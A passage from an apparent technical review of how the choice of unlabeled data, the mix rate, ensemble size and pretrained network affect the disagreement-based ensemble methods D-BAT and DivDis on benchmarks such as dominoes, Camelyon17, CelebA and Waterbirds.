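Pagliardini and colleagues also used labeled validation images, which in several tasks came from the test distribution. The test distribution could therefore have influenced training decisions even when the unlabeled set came from a different distribution.

For the dominoes and the colored digits, the validation images had a random spurious feature in both the matched and the mismatched runs. In the mismatched photograph task, the unlabeled set had no cars or trucks, but the validation set had labeled cars and trucks with random digits. Those labels make it possible to tell which of the two models relies less on the digit.

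Office-Home's validation images were photographs, like its test images, even when the unlabeled images were art. Pagliardini and colleagues also used the validation labels to choose the penalty weight α from seven values between one millionth and 1. Even with this tuning on photographs, D-BAT did not improve on a single ERM model when the unlabeled images were art.

In both Camelyon17 runs, the validation labels used for model selection came from hospital 4. Its mismatched run is therefore the only one of the five in which neither the unlabeled data nor the validation labels came from the test distribution. A user who has some labeled data from one new hospital and wants to deploy at another is in roughly this position. Hospital 4 is not one of the training hospitals, so a user with only training labels would have less information for choosing a model.

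The three surviving shares are hard to compare because the selectors differed in quality. The 86% and the 34% reflect what D-BAT loses when only the unlabeled set is wrong and a good selector is still available. The 66% for Camelyon17 was measured with a selector that was also slightly wrong, though the matched run used the same selector.

### How reliable is the Camelyon17 result?

Camelyon17 is the most realistic of the mismatched tests, but it is unusually noisy. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, reports a standard deviation of 6.4 points across 10 random seeds for the accuracy of ERM models at the test hospital. It therefore asks researchers to submit 10 runs for this dataset, compared with three for others. Sagawa and colleagues found standard deviations of 7.2 points without image alterations and 7.4 with them. Because of this variability, WILDS's *Get started* guide advises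 against developing methods on Camelyon17 alone.

The variation also appears across different kinds of models, not just across runs of one network. *Accuracy on the Line* compared many kinds of models on Camelyon17. Among those with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The wide range remained after averaging each model over ten runs.

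Pagliardini and colleagues averaged over three seeds and report much smaller standard deviations of 0.4 points for ERM, 0.3 for matched D-BAT and 1.4 for mismatched D-BAT. Training on unlabeled slides may make results steadier, since the two most successful methods that used them in the WILDS comparison had standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.0. But this cannot explain the small spread of the ERM models, which used no unlabeled slides. Three runs also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

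The following estimates are rough and don't come from any of the papers. If single ERM runs really have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the average of three has a standard error of about 3.7. An ERM baseline 3.7 points higher would lower the share of D-BAT's gain that survived the mismatch from 66% to 53%, and one 3.7 points lower would raise it to 74%. If all three averages were that noisy, the difference between any two would have a standard error of about 5.2 points, more than the 4.3 points that separate the matched and mismatched results. There is fairly good evidence that D-BAT beat ERM with the matched set, but the exact share that survived the mismatch is uncertain.

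For Camelyon17, Pagliardini and colleagues set α, the weight on the agreement penalty, to one millionth. This was the smallest of the six values they tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. The penalty is very weak at that weight. Differentiating the published formula shows that, for a single image, the penalty's gradient with respect to the second model's log-odds has a magnitude of at most α, or 0.000001. For a labeled patch, the gradient of the loss is still 0.01 in magnitude when the model gives the correct answer 99% probability, which is ten thousand times as large.

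Such a weak term seems unlikely to add 12.8 points by itself, although small effects can accumulate over 60 passes through the training data. ResNet-50, the network in this experiment, rescales its internal signals by their average and spread in the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of both for later use. If unlabeled slides from a new hospital passed through the network during training, they might also have helped by adapting these running averages to the new stain, even without the disagreement term.

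This explanation is speculative, but an experiment could check it by setting α to zero while still passing the unlabeled slides through the second model. None of the six α values tested was zero, and the ERM baseline does not see the unlabeled slides, so the comparison with ERM measures the combined effect of the extra images and the disagreement. The dominoes give clearer evidence for disagreement itself, because the ERM models trained on them scored almost exactly what a digit classifier would.

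### DivDis on Camelyon17

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Camelyon17, where it reached 90.4% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. They call the unlabeled patches target data and compare DivDis with methods that used unlabeled target data, but they say the patches came from the official unlabeled validation set. The WILDS guide lists the unlabeled validation and test sets separately, and Sagawa and colleagues assign the first to hospital 4 and the second to hospital 5. The 90.4% is therefore a mismatched result by the benchmark's definitions.

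This makes it more impressive in one respect. The competing results come from Sagawa and colleagues, whose methods had unlabeled patches from the test hospital itself:

| Method | Unlabeled patches from | Accuracy at hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with altered images | None | 82.0% |
| Noisy Student | Hospital 5 | 86.7% |
| SwAV | Hospital 5 | 91.4% |
| DivDis | Hospital 4 | 90.4% |
| D-BAT, mismatched | Hospital 4 | 88.8% |
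| D-BAT, matched | Hospital 5 | 93.1% |

Noisy Student repeatedly labels the unlabeled images with its own predictions and trains a new model on them. SwAV first trains the network to group similar unlabeled images and then trains it on the labeled ones. Lee and colleagues include Noisy Student and four weaker methods in their comparison, but not SwAV, which scored a point higher than DivDis. The standard deviations are about two points, so SwAV and DivDis are effectively tied.

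The result cannot show how much DivDis lost from the mismatch, because Lee and colleagues did not report a run with patches from hospital 5. They also did not train their own ERM baseline for this comparison. The published ERM figures are 70.8% without altered images and 82.0% with them, so DivDis's gain over ERM could be about 20 points or about 8. The table also combines different training procedures, so it is not a sound basis for ranking D-BAT against DivDis. But both methods did well at hospital 5 after training on unlabeled patches from hospital 4.

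### Unlabeled data from other domains in WILDS

The WILDS benchmark offers only limited evidence about mismatched unlabeled data. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight datasets and tested several methods that use such data, but none that trains models to disagree. They took the unlabeled examples from the test domains where they could. For two datasets, no such examples were available, so they used other domains of the same type.

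One of the two is iWildCam, where a model must identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The test pictures come from 48 cameras that are absent from the training data, and the unlabeled set has 819,120 pictures from another 3,215 cameras. ERM scored 32.2 on a measure that gives every species equal weight. None of the six methods with access to the unlabeled pictures did better, with scores ranging from 27.9 to 32.1.

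The other is CivilComments, where a model must recognize toxic comments. It has more than 1.5 million additional unlabeled comments. Using the unlabeled comments made no real difference to accuracy on the worst group, which was 66.6% for ERM and between 65.7% and 66.9% for the methods that used them.

The mismatch may not explain these failures, because unlabeled data from the test domains often didn't help either. It clearly improved results only on Camelyon17 and a set of satellite images. On four other datasets, no method improved on ERM, even with unlabeled data from the test countries, farms, molecules or reviewers. Sagawa and colleagues used only one type of unlabeled data for each dataset, so they didn't compare matched and mismatched data on the same task.

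The species in the pictures from other cameras are known, and when Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model with those labels included, its score rose from 32.2 to 44.0. This suggests that the pictures contained a good deal of information relevant to the test cameras, but that the methods could not extract it without labels.

### Swapping the unlabeled set on ImageNet

More recently, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) swapped the unlabeled set on one task in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They trained ensembles of five models on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied the disagreement losses of D-BAT and DivDis to two alternative unlabeled sets. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because an earlier type of network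 got them wrong.

With D-BAT's loss, the averaged ensemble scored 45.2% on ImageNet-R whether its members were trained to disagree on ImageNet-R or on ImageNet-A. With DivDis's loss, it scored 45.2% on ImageNet-R when its members were trained to disagree on ImageNet-A, but only 41.8% when they were trained to disagree on ImageNet-R itself.

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the choice of unlabeled set has little influence on their results. That is true of these experiments, but it is weak evidence that disagreement training tolerates a mismatch, because the training provided almost no benefit that a mismatch could reduce. A single ordinary model scored 44.7% on ImageNet-R, only half a point less than the ensemble trained with D-BAT's loss.

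The ensemble members also barely differed. On slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, the five models trained with D-BAT's loss gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, where 1 means they all agree and 5 means they all differ. Five models trained normally from different random seeds gave 1.09. If the loss hardly makes the models disagree, the choice of unlabeled images cannot matter much.

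The setup may explain this. Rubinstein and colleagues started from a large pretrained network and trained only the last two layers of each member. They also trained the members together, which Pagliardini and colleagues had advised against. ImageNet has no planted shortcut that predicts every label, so there is less to gain from finding an alternative to an ordinary model.

DivDis may score lower with the matched set because forcing the models to disagree causes errors on images they already classify correctly. If the members must disagree on the same kind of images that appear in the test, those errors directly lower the averaged ensemble's score. On the dominoes, however, the ERM model misclassifies half of the test images, so disagreement could correct many mistakes.

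## How much depends on how often the features conflict in the unlabeled set?

How much the mix rate matters differs a good deal between datasets. In 2023, Benoit and colleagues varied the mix rate of the unlabeled set while keeping the training and test images the same. On digits joined to photographs, D-BAT and DivDis lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the mix rate was unsuited to the method. On pictures of faces, moving between mix rates of 0.5 and 1 changed accuracy by less than two points. In their earlier mismatched dominoes tests, Pagliardini and colleagues instead changed the content of the unlabeled images and left the digit random.

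### One test set and many unlabeled sets

Benoit and colleagues used both kinds of dominoes, with photographs and with clothing. For the unlabeled set of the photograph version, they took equal numbers of digits and photographs and paired a chosen share of them, called the mix rate, the opposite way from the training images. At a mix rate of 1, every 0 is paired with a truck and every 1 with a car. At 0.5, the digit carries no information about the vehicle. At 0, the unlabeled images have the same pairings as the training images. The test images always have a mix rate of 0.5.

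The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and measured the accuracy of the best classifier each method produced. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1. DivDis did best at 0.5, both in its original form and the version that trains its classifiers one after another. The clothing results followed the same pattern.

Benoit and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't state the accuracy at each mix rate or where the 30-point drop occurs. Part of the drop may be near a mix rate of 0, where the features hardly ever conflict and every method should fall to chance. On both datasets, all the methods got steadily worse as the mix rate fell from 0.5 to 0.

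Lee and colleagues also plot accuracy on dominoes against a "mix ratio", but theirs measures how far the labeled training data departs from a complete correlation. The plot therefore doesn't show how a poorly chosen unlabeled set affects accuracy.

### Disagreement on every input or on half of them

To explain the pattern, Benoit and colleagues used the toy problem from Lee and colleagues, in which each input is a point in a square. The correct label is 1 in the right half and 0 in the left half, so the intended boundary is a vertical line through the center. The shortcut is a horizontal line, with 1 below it and 0 above. The training points come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, where both lines give the correct label. The two lines conflict in the other two quarters.

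The analysis allows only straight boundaries through the center and assumes that the first classifier has learned the shortcut. The second classifier then depends on what each loss asks for:

1. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second classifier disagrees with the first on every unlabeled point.
2. DivDis's mutual information is lowest when the two are independent, which here means that they disagree on half of the points.
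3. At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabeled points lie in the two conflicting quarters. The vertical line disagrees with the shortcut on all of them, so it suits D-BAT. DivDis prefers a diagonal line that cuts both quarters in half.
4. At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabeled points cover the whole square evenly. The vertical line now disagrees with the shortcut on exactly half of them, so it suits DivDis. Only the reverse of the shortcut disagrees on all of them, and that is what D-BAT prefers.

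This is Proposition 1 of Benoit and colleagues. Their proof also shows that, at mix rates m in between, the DivDis boundary is tilted away from the vertical by arctan((2m − 1)/m). The accuracies in the following table follow from this geometry for test points spread evenly over the square, and are not in the paper.

| Mix rate | Second classifier, D-BAT | Test accuracy | Second classifier, sequential DivDis | Test accuracy |
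|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended boundary | 100% | Tilted by 45° | 75% |
| 0.75 | Reverse of the shortcut | 50% | Tilted by 34° | 83% |
| 0.5 | Reverse of the shortcut | 50% | Intended boundary | 100% |

DivDis degrades gradually as the features conflict less often in the unlabeled set, because its boundary turns smoothly. In the proof, D-BAT jumps to the reversed shortcut as soon as the unlabeled set contains any region where the features agree. But when Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points, D-BAT's boundary also turned gradually. They attribute the difference from the proof to the finite sample, which contains only some of the points in the region where the features agree.

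The result also held for a small three-layer neural network at mix rates of 0.5 and 1. D-BAT found the intended boundary only at a mix rate of 1, and at 0.75 and 0.5 its disagreement term made it misclassify training points. Sequential DivDis found the intended boundary at 0.5, and its disagreement term never conflicted with fitting the labels. The proof does not cover the original DivDis, which trains both heads at once, because their interaction is harder to analyze. In experiments, the original DivDis recovered both features at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the intended one at 1.

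In 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues argued against mutual information with a demonstration that corresponds to a mix rate of 1. Among the boundaries that fit the training labels, the vertical line had the highest disagreement and the diagonal had the lowest mutual information. Proposition 1 shows that the ranking of the two losses reverses when the unlabeled set is balanced.

### How the proof treats the training labels

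Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT prefers the reversed shortcut whatever the classification loss and whatever the weight α on the penalty, even though the reversed shortcut gets every training point wrong and D-BAT also minimizes the classification loss. Their proof assumes that every classifier is completely certain of its answers. Under that assumption, D-BAT's penalty is infinite (−log 0) if the second classifier agrees with the first on even one unlabeled point.

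This step needs a classification loss that stays finite. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is also infinite for a classifier that is certain of a wrong label, and the reversed shortcut is certain and wrong on the whole training set. With cross-entropy, every boundary would have an infinite total at a mix rate of 0.5, so the proof would not single out any of them. The paper does not discuss this problem, but it does say that the result requires a large enough α when the classifiers are less certain, and the experiments support this.

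A short calculation, also not in the paper, indicates how large. Suppose the first model is certain and the second can choose its probabilities freely, as in the two-feature theorem of Pagliardini and colleagues. A share 1 − m of the unlabeled inputs looks just like training data. On those inputs the labels favor one answer and the penalty favors the other, and the best compromise gives the wrong label a probability of

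α(1 − m) / (1 + α(1 − m))

This exceeds one half once α(1 − m) is greater than 1. At a mix rate of 0.5, the second model starts to get its training examples wrong when α passes 2. Benoit and colleagues set α to 5 for D-BAT in their main dominoes experiments to see what happens when training fully optimizes the disagreement. At that weight, the formula predicts errors on the training data at any mix rate below 0.8. At a mix rate of 1, the conflict disappears and α can be arbitrarily large.

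D-BAT's original derivation did not allow this trade. Pagliardini and colleagues first required the second model to fit the training labels as well as possible and to disagree only within that limit. They then replaced the limit with a weighted penalty to make training practical. If the limit held strictly in the toy problem, only boundaries from the horizontal to the vertical would qualify. Of these, the vertical boundary disagrees with the shortcut most often at every mix rate above 0, so choosing the boundary with the most disagreements would always select the intended one.

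A strict limit would not fix DivDis at a mix rate of 1, because the diagonal line also fits every training label. It would help only at rates of 0.5 or less. At those rates, no boundary that fits the labels can disagree with the shortcut on more than half of the unlabeled points, and the vertical boundary comes closest to half. DivDis therefore fails at high mix rates because independence is the wrong target, unlike D-BAT, which fails at low rates because disagreement outweighs the labels.

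### Why D-BAT still did well on its own balanced dominoes

In the matched experiments of Pagliardini and colleagues, the digit was random in the unlabeled set, which gives a mix rate of 0.5. D-BAT's accuracy there should be about 50% under Proposition 1, but it was 94.8% on the clothing and 73.3% on the photographs.

The penalty weight, α, probably explains much of the difference. Pagliardini and colleagues never set it above 1, and at a weight of 1 the formula above gives the wrong label a probability of only one third at this mix rate. Both groups used versions of LeNet on the dominoes, so network architecture is a less likely cause.

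The two sets of results are compatible in any case, because D-BAT can improve a great deal on ERM with a balanced set and still do worse than it would with conflicts alone. Its 73.3% accuracy on the photographs leaves plenty of room for that. On the clothing, its accuracy was 94.8%, so a balanced set lowered it by at most 5.2 points under the conditions that Pagliardini and colleagues used. The 30-point figure is therefore not a general estimate of how much the wrong rate reduces accuracy.

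Lee and colleagues used balanced unlabeled sets to test DivDis on their toy problem, dominoes and Waterbirds, so there is no such contrast to explain. DivDis works best at this mix rate.

### A smaller effect on faces

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each annotated with 40 attributes such as smiling or wavy hair. Lee and colleagues chose one attribute as the label and another as the spurious feature, and made the two completely correlated in the training set, as they had with Waterbirds. In one version, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick. Benoit and colleagues made their own version with hair color as the label and gender as the spurious feature, as Sagawa and colleagues had done before.

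They trained at three mix rates and report average test accuracy:

| Mix rate of the unlabeled set | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at the rate that Proposition 1 predicts, but D-BAT lost only 1.8 points at a rate of 0.5, and DivDis lost only 1.3 points at a rate of 1. These differences are probably real, since they are larger than the reported standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points. Even at D-BAT's best rate, DivDis did just as well as D-BAT.

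Removing the conflicts altogether hurt performance much more. Compared with a mix rate of 0, D-BAT gained 10.0 points at its best rate and 82% of that at the other nonzero rate. DivDis gained 12.9 points at its best rate and 90% of that at the other. The paper does not report these percentages, which are calculated from its table. On CelebA, then, having many conflicts in the unlabeled set mattered far more than having the ideal rate of them. However, the experiment did not test rates between 0 and 0.5, where real unlabeled data may often fall, because a shortcut that works well in training is likely to work fairly often elsewhere.

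Average accuracy may also understate the effect. An ERM model averaged 73.1% on Lee and colleagues' version of CelebA with attractiveness as the label and smiling as the spurious feature, but 41.1% on its worst group. Benoit and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy for the three mix rates, so a two-point difference in average accuracy could hide a larger one among people whose gender is misleading about the label.

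### Matching deployment is not the goal

The dominoes experiments show that whether an unlabeled set resembles deployment is a separate question from whether it suits the loss. With a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabeled dominoes match the test images in both content and pairing, which makes them the ideal set by the usual advice. D-BAT did better with a set in which every pair was reversed, even though that set as a whole looks nothing like the test distribution. Matching deployment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the best result.

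A classifier that has learned the intended feature is right at any mix rate, so the unlabeled set only has to lead training to that classifier. For D-BAT, an unlabeled zero with a car adds no information beyond the labels, and it pushes the second model toward a mistake.

The balanced test also prevents a misleading perfect score. If the features conflicted in every test image, a D-BAT model that merely predicted the opposite of what the digit indicates would classify every image correctly.

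Someone using D-BAT would ideally remove unlabeled inputs on which the features agree. That is hard to do because they don't know which feature is spurious.

### Tuning the penalty or mixing the losses

The calculation above suggests that a smaller α might repair D-BAT's result at a mix rate of 0.5. Benoit and colleagues tested this on the photograph dominoes. At each mix rate they tried several weights for both methods and kept the one with the best accuracy on labeled validation images, which were balanced like the test images. This is more help than most users would have, but the pattern hardly changed. D-BAT still did best at 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy. (Adding more classifiers to the ensemble did not close the gap either, as the next section explains.)

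The idealized calculation assumes that the second model can pick any answer for any combination of features with equal ease, but a real network strongly favors the digit and has to be pushed away from it before it learns anything about vehicles. At a mix rate of 0.5, a small α probably leaves the model relying on the digit and a large one probably makes it contradict the labels, so no value of α avoids both problems. This trade-off does not exist at a mix rate of 1. The clothing is easier to learn, which may be why a modest α was enough for Pagliardini and colleagues on that task. The tuning experiment covers only the photographs, so it does not show whether tuning would also fail on an easier task.

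Benoit and colleagues propose two other remedies, which they did not test. One is to weight the two losses according to an estimate of the mix rate. The other is to collect unlabeled data with a particular mix rate.

Estimating the mix rate requires some labels. If the first model relies entirely on the shortcut, it is wrong exactly where the features conflict, so the mix rate equals its error rate on the unlabeled set. A person could estimate this by labeling a random sample and counting the model's errors, though this procedure is not from the paper. The standard error would be at most 5 percentage points with 100 labels and 12.5 with 16. The labels that DivDis collects by active querying would overstate the rate, because they come from the inputs on which the heads differ most. The estimate would also be misleading if the first model used a blend of features, since some of its errors would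 then be unrelated to the shortcut.

### What a single rate leaves out

Benoit and colleagues described the unlabeled data only by its mix rate, and they worked mainly with images. They expect their conclusions to hold for other kinds of data, but the only other kind they tested was the points in a square. Daniels and colleagues repeated the comparison on six datasets in 2025, as a later section describes.

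The dominoes also hold constant the things most likely to change along with the rate in practice. The unlabeled images contain the same digits and vehicles as the training images, and nothing shows which set an image came from. In the earlier example with blue-tinted photographs, which had a mix rate of 0.5, recognizing the tint had a lower D-BAT penalty than looking at the animal. At a mix rate of 1, by the same calculation, both have a penalty of 0.20, so recognizing the tint no longer has an advantage. A set consisting entirely of conflicts might thus protect D-BAT against a visible difference in source as well as against the wrong rate. Testing this would require varying the rate and the content together, which neither Pagliardini and colleagues nor Benoit and colleagues did.

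## Can more members or a better model make up for the wrong unlabeled set?

Experiments with up to 64 members have found little benefit from training more of them. If nobody knows which shortcut will fail in deployment, a larger ensemble might include a member that relies on something that still works. Pagliardini and colleagues picture D-BAT this way, as an ensemble spread out over all the classifiers that fit the labels, but actually covering those classifiers would take far too many members. The choice of network and pretraining has made much more difference, though the best network depends on the unlabeled set.

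### How many members would cover every possibility?

A large neural network can fit almost any labels, so the training labels don't firmly limit how it classifies inputs unlike the training data. There are qⁿ ways to label n such inputs with q classes, or about 10³⁰ for 100 photographs and two classes.

Choosing members that disagree widely does not guarantee that one of them will be close to the truth. Benoit and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that, with two classes, an ensemble can have 2n − 1 members of which any two agree on at most half of the n inputs, yet none is right on more than half.

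The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. The four rows of a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix, together with their negatives, give eight ways to label four photographs. In this example, which is not from the paper, plus means "cow" and minus means "camel". Photographs 1 and 3 show cows on sand, and photographs 2 and 4 show camels on grass, so the second row labels all four correctly.

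| Labeling | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow | 2 |
| Row 2 (the truth) | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel | 4 |
| Row 3 | Cow | Cow | Camel | Camel | 2 |
| Row 4 | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| Negative of row 1 | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel | 2 |
| Negative of row 2 | Camel | Cow | Camel | Cow | 0 |
| Negative of row 3 | Camel | Camel | Cow | Cow | 2 |
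| Negative of row 4 | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel | 2 |

An ensemble made of the seven wrong labelings is as diverse as possible. Its members split four to three on every photograph, which is the lowest average agreement seven members can have with two classes. But its best member is right only half the time, and a majority vote is wrong on every photograph because four members always choose the wrong animal.

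DivDis would reject some of these members, because its label-balance term penalizes the two constant labelings and its mutual-information term penalizes exact opposites. But the negative of row 2, which a background classifier would output, is independent of both row 3 and row 4. Those three heads satisfy both terms perfectly, and none is right more than half the time.

The proposition omits the condition that a Hadamard matrix of order n must exist, which is possible only if n is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The statement is false for three inputs, for example, but this matters little for the argument. The number 2n − 1 is also the maximum. By the Plotkin bound, a standard result in coding theory, at least one member must beat chance, though perhaps by a single input, once the ensemble has 2n equally diverse members, twice as many as there are inputs.

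Proposition 2 shows that a diverse but useless ensemble exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. No obvious property of the photographs separates the first two from the last two, so a network is unlikely to learn row 3. The network's tendency to learn some rules more readily than others protects a real ensemble.

### Extra members can exclude the intended feature

With two classes, D-BAT can make at most two members disagree with each other on the same photograph. If the first predicts "cow" and the second "camel", a third must agree with one of them. When the first two are certain, the third member's average penalty on that photograph is lowest, at 0.69, if it gives each animal a probability of 50%, so training rewards it for being undecided rather than for finding another feature. This minimum follows from the published formula, although the papers do not discuss it.

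The effect is worse when a shortcut still works on the unlabeled set but fails in deployment. In the earlier example, a watermark identifies camels everywhere except in deployment. Suppose the first member has learned the background and the second has learned the watermark. A third member that learned the animal would be the only one to work in deployment. But it would give the same answers as the second member on every unlabeled photograph, and both D-BAT and DivDis penalize that agreement.

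Disagreement training discourages an ensemble's members from using different features if those features give the same predictions on the unlabeled set. Ordinary ensemble training doesn't discourage this, although the members may still all rely on the same shortcut. No published experiment seems to have tested a larger ensemble with this kind of unlabeled set.

### From two members to sixty-four

Benoit and colleagues varied the ensemble size and the mix rate on the photograph dominoes. Larger ensembles did not recover the accuracy lost to an unsuitable mix rate.

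They also tried two to five members on Office-Home and on Waterbirds with a complete correlation. To test whether extra members could make up for a less suitable network, they used the second-best of the ten networks they had compared. The table gives the best member's accuracy, which for Waterbirds is its worst-group accuracy.

| Task and method | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best network, 2 members |
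|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

The largest gain was 2.3 points, for DivDis with three heads on Waterbirds, where the standard deviations were 6 to 10 points. D-BAT's scores cannot fall, because it keeps its earlier members when it trains a new one. Its third, fourth and fifth members scored about 45% each on Waterbirds, but between 60.8% and 62.6% on Office-Home, about as well as the second. That fits the argument above, since Office-Home has 65 classes and later members can therefore give many other answers.

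DivDis got worse on Waterbirds as the number of heads rose toward 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training stops optimizing the disagreement term properly beyond about eight heads, because the term is an average over all pairs. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads would raise the average by only about 0.0003. They suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead. The decline may therefore be due to this loss rather than a limit on large ensembles. They did not test D-BAT at this size because of the compute required.

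More heads also make selection harder. Under the formula of Lee and colleagues, picking the best of 64 heads with 95% confidence requires labels for 63 randomly chosen examples if that head leads by 50 points, up from 36 for two heads. If it leads by only 5 points, the number rises to almost 6,300, though a wrong choice would then do less harm.

### Where a larger ensemble helped

Extra heads work well when there are few rules to cover. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on their points in a square, and together the heads spanned the straight boundaries that fit the labels, from horizontal to vertical. If 20 such boundaries were evenly spaced by angle, any boundary in that range would be within 2.4 degrees of one of them and would differ from it on at most about 2% of the square. This result doesn't carry over to deep networks, because their possible rules don't vary along a single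 angle.

A harder test used collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, all four predict the label. In the unlabeled set they vary independently. Lee and colleagues then tested how well the best head could classify by each image alone:

| Feature | Two heads | Four heads | Reported upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
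| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Two extra heads clearly helped with the house numbers. One reason is that with four independent features, each of the four heads can learn a different one. With only two features, no third rule based on them can fit the labels and be independent of both.

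Even so, accuracy on the photographs remained close to chance. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the best of four heads achieved only 18% of the possible improvement over chance on the photographs, compared with 63% on the house numbers. If the photograph had been the intended feature, four heads would not have been enough, even with an unlabeled set that separated every feature. A version of the collages with twice the resolution gave 52.7%.

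Other evidence for larger ensembles comes from averaging the members instead of choosing one. Pagliardini and colleagues found that averaged D-BAT ensembles of up to five models beat ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds and Office-Home, but they tested this only with unlabeled data that matched deployment.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 members on ImageNet in 2024. Their method makes members disagree on training images that the ensemble finds difficult, so it needs no separate unlabeled set. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, accuracy rose from 48.7% when averaging five members to 53.8% when averaging 50. For ordinary models trained with varied settings, it rose from 46.5% to 48.5%.

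Choosing the single best member gained much less. The best of five ordinary models with varied settings scored 45.4%, and the best of 50 scored 45.6%. The best member of a five-member diversified ensemble did about as well. Averaging can cancel errors that different members make on different images, but it does not correct the ensemble's answer when most members follow a shortcut and only one is right. ImageNet has no planted shortcut, so it favors averaging.

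### What the network and its pretraining favor

If diversity alone does not lead to the intended feature, something else must have done so in the successful experiments. Benoit and colleagues looked for it with the agreement score, which measures how often two copies of a network agree on new inputs after being trained on the same labeling from different random starting points. A high score means the labeling is natural for the network.

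They applied it to a CIFAR-10 task with two groups of five classes, a planted shortcut and a balanced unlabeled set. The correct labeling scored 0.83, and one that was correct on the training images but random elsewhere scored 0.63. The labelings that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were very different from the arbitrary labelings in Proposition 2. But their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%, which shows that a rule a network learns readily can still be wrong.

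Pretraining can change which rules a model learns most easily. On Waterbirds, the agreement scores were similar with and without it, but pretraining on labeled ImageNet photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. ImageNet's categories include dozens of kinds of birds, which probably makes a bird's appearance easier for the model to use. If so, the ImageNet labels supplied information about the intended feature that neither the Waterbirds labels nor the disagreement term provided.

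This table shows four of the ten combinations of network and pretraining in the larger comparison, again with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
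| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/16, filling in hidden patches | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |

In the full comparison, the best choice beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points, depending on the task and the method. The exact scores warrant some caution, since the pretrained ResNet50 reached 70.5% with DivDis here, but 81.3% in the agreement-score experiment and 82.4% in the original work by Lee and colleagues. For this comparison, Benoit and colleagues switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally uses.

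On Office-Home, ERM with the best network already had most of D-BAT's advantage, and the disagreement loss added only 3.3 points. On Waterbirds, the same loss added 37.6 points to the ResNet50 pretrained with labels, but only 6.4 points to the one without pretraining.

General quality is a poor guide to choosing a pretrained network. The vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the pretrained networks but was well behind the best on both tasks. The transformer pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home but scored 22.7% with DivDis on Waterbirds. All ten options date from 2021 or earlier, so newer networks might do better, but finding out which one works would still require suitable labeled data.

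### The best network depends on the unlabeled set

In the experiment with two spurious labelings mentioned earlier, Benoit and colleagues showed that changing only the unlabeled set can reverse which of two networks does better. They compared ResNet18, a smaller convolutional network, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that has no built-in treatment of neighboring pixels. The tools came from *Task Discovery* (2022), in which Atanov, Filatov and colleagues searched for labelings that a given network learns consistently, even if the labelings mean nothing to a person. They used these labelings to split images so that the network fails on the test set after learning from the training set.

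The experiment had four steps:

1. The correct labeling separated CIFAR-10 into airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer on one side and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks on the other.
2. Two spurious labelings came from the earlier search. The MLP learned one of them more readily than the correct labeling, and ResNet18 did the same with the other.
3. The training set contained about 12,000 images on which all three labelings agreed, so each network could fit the labels with its own favorite.
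4. Each of two unlabeled sets contained about 24,000 images. In one, the MLP's favorite was always wrong and ResNet18's was right half the time. In the other, the roles were reversed.

They then trained two D-BAT models of each type on each unlabeled set and tested them on held-out images from the same distribution.

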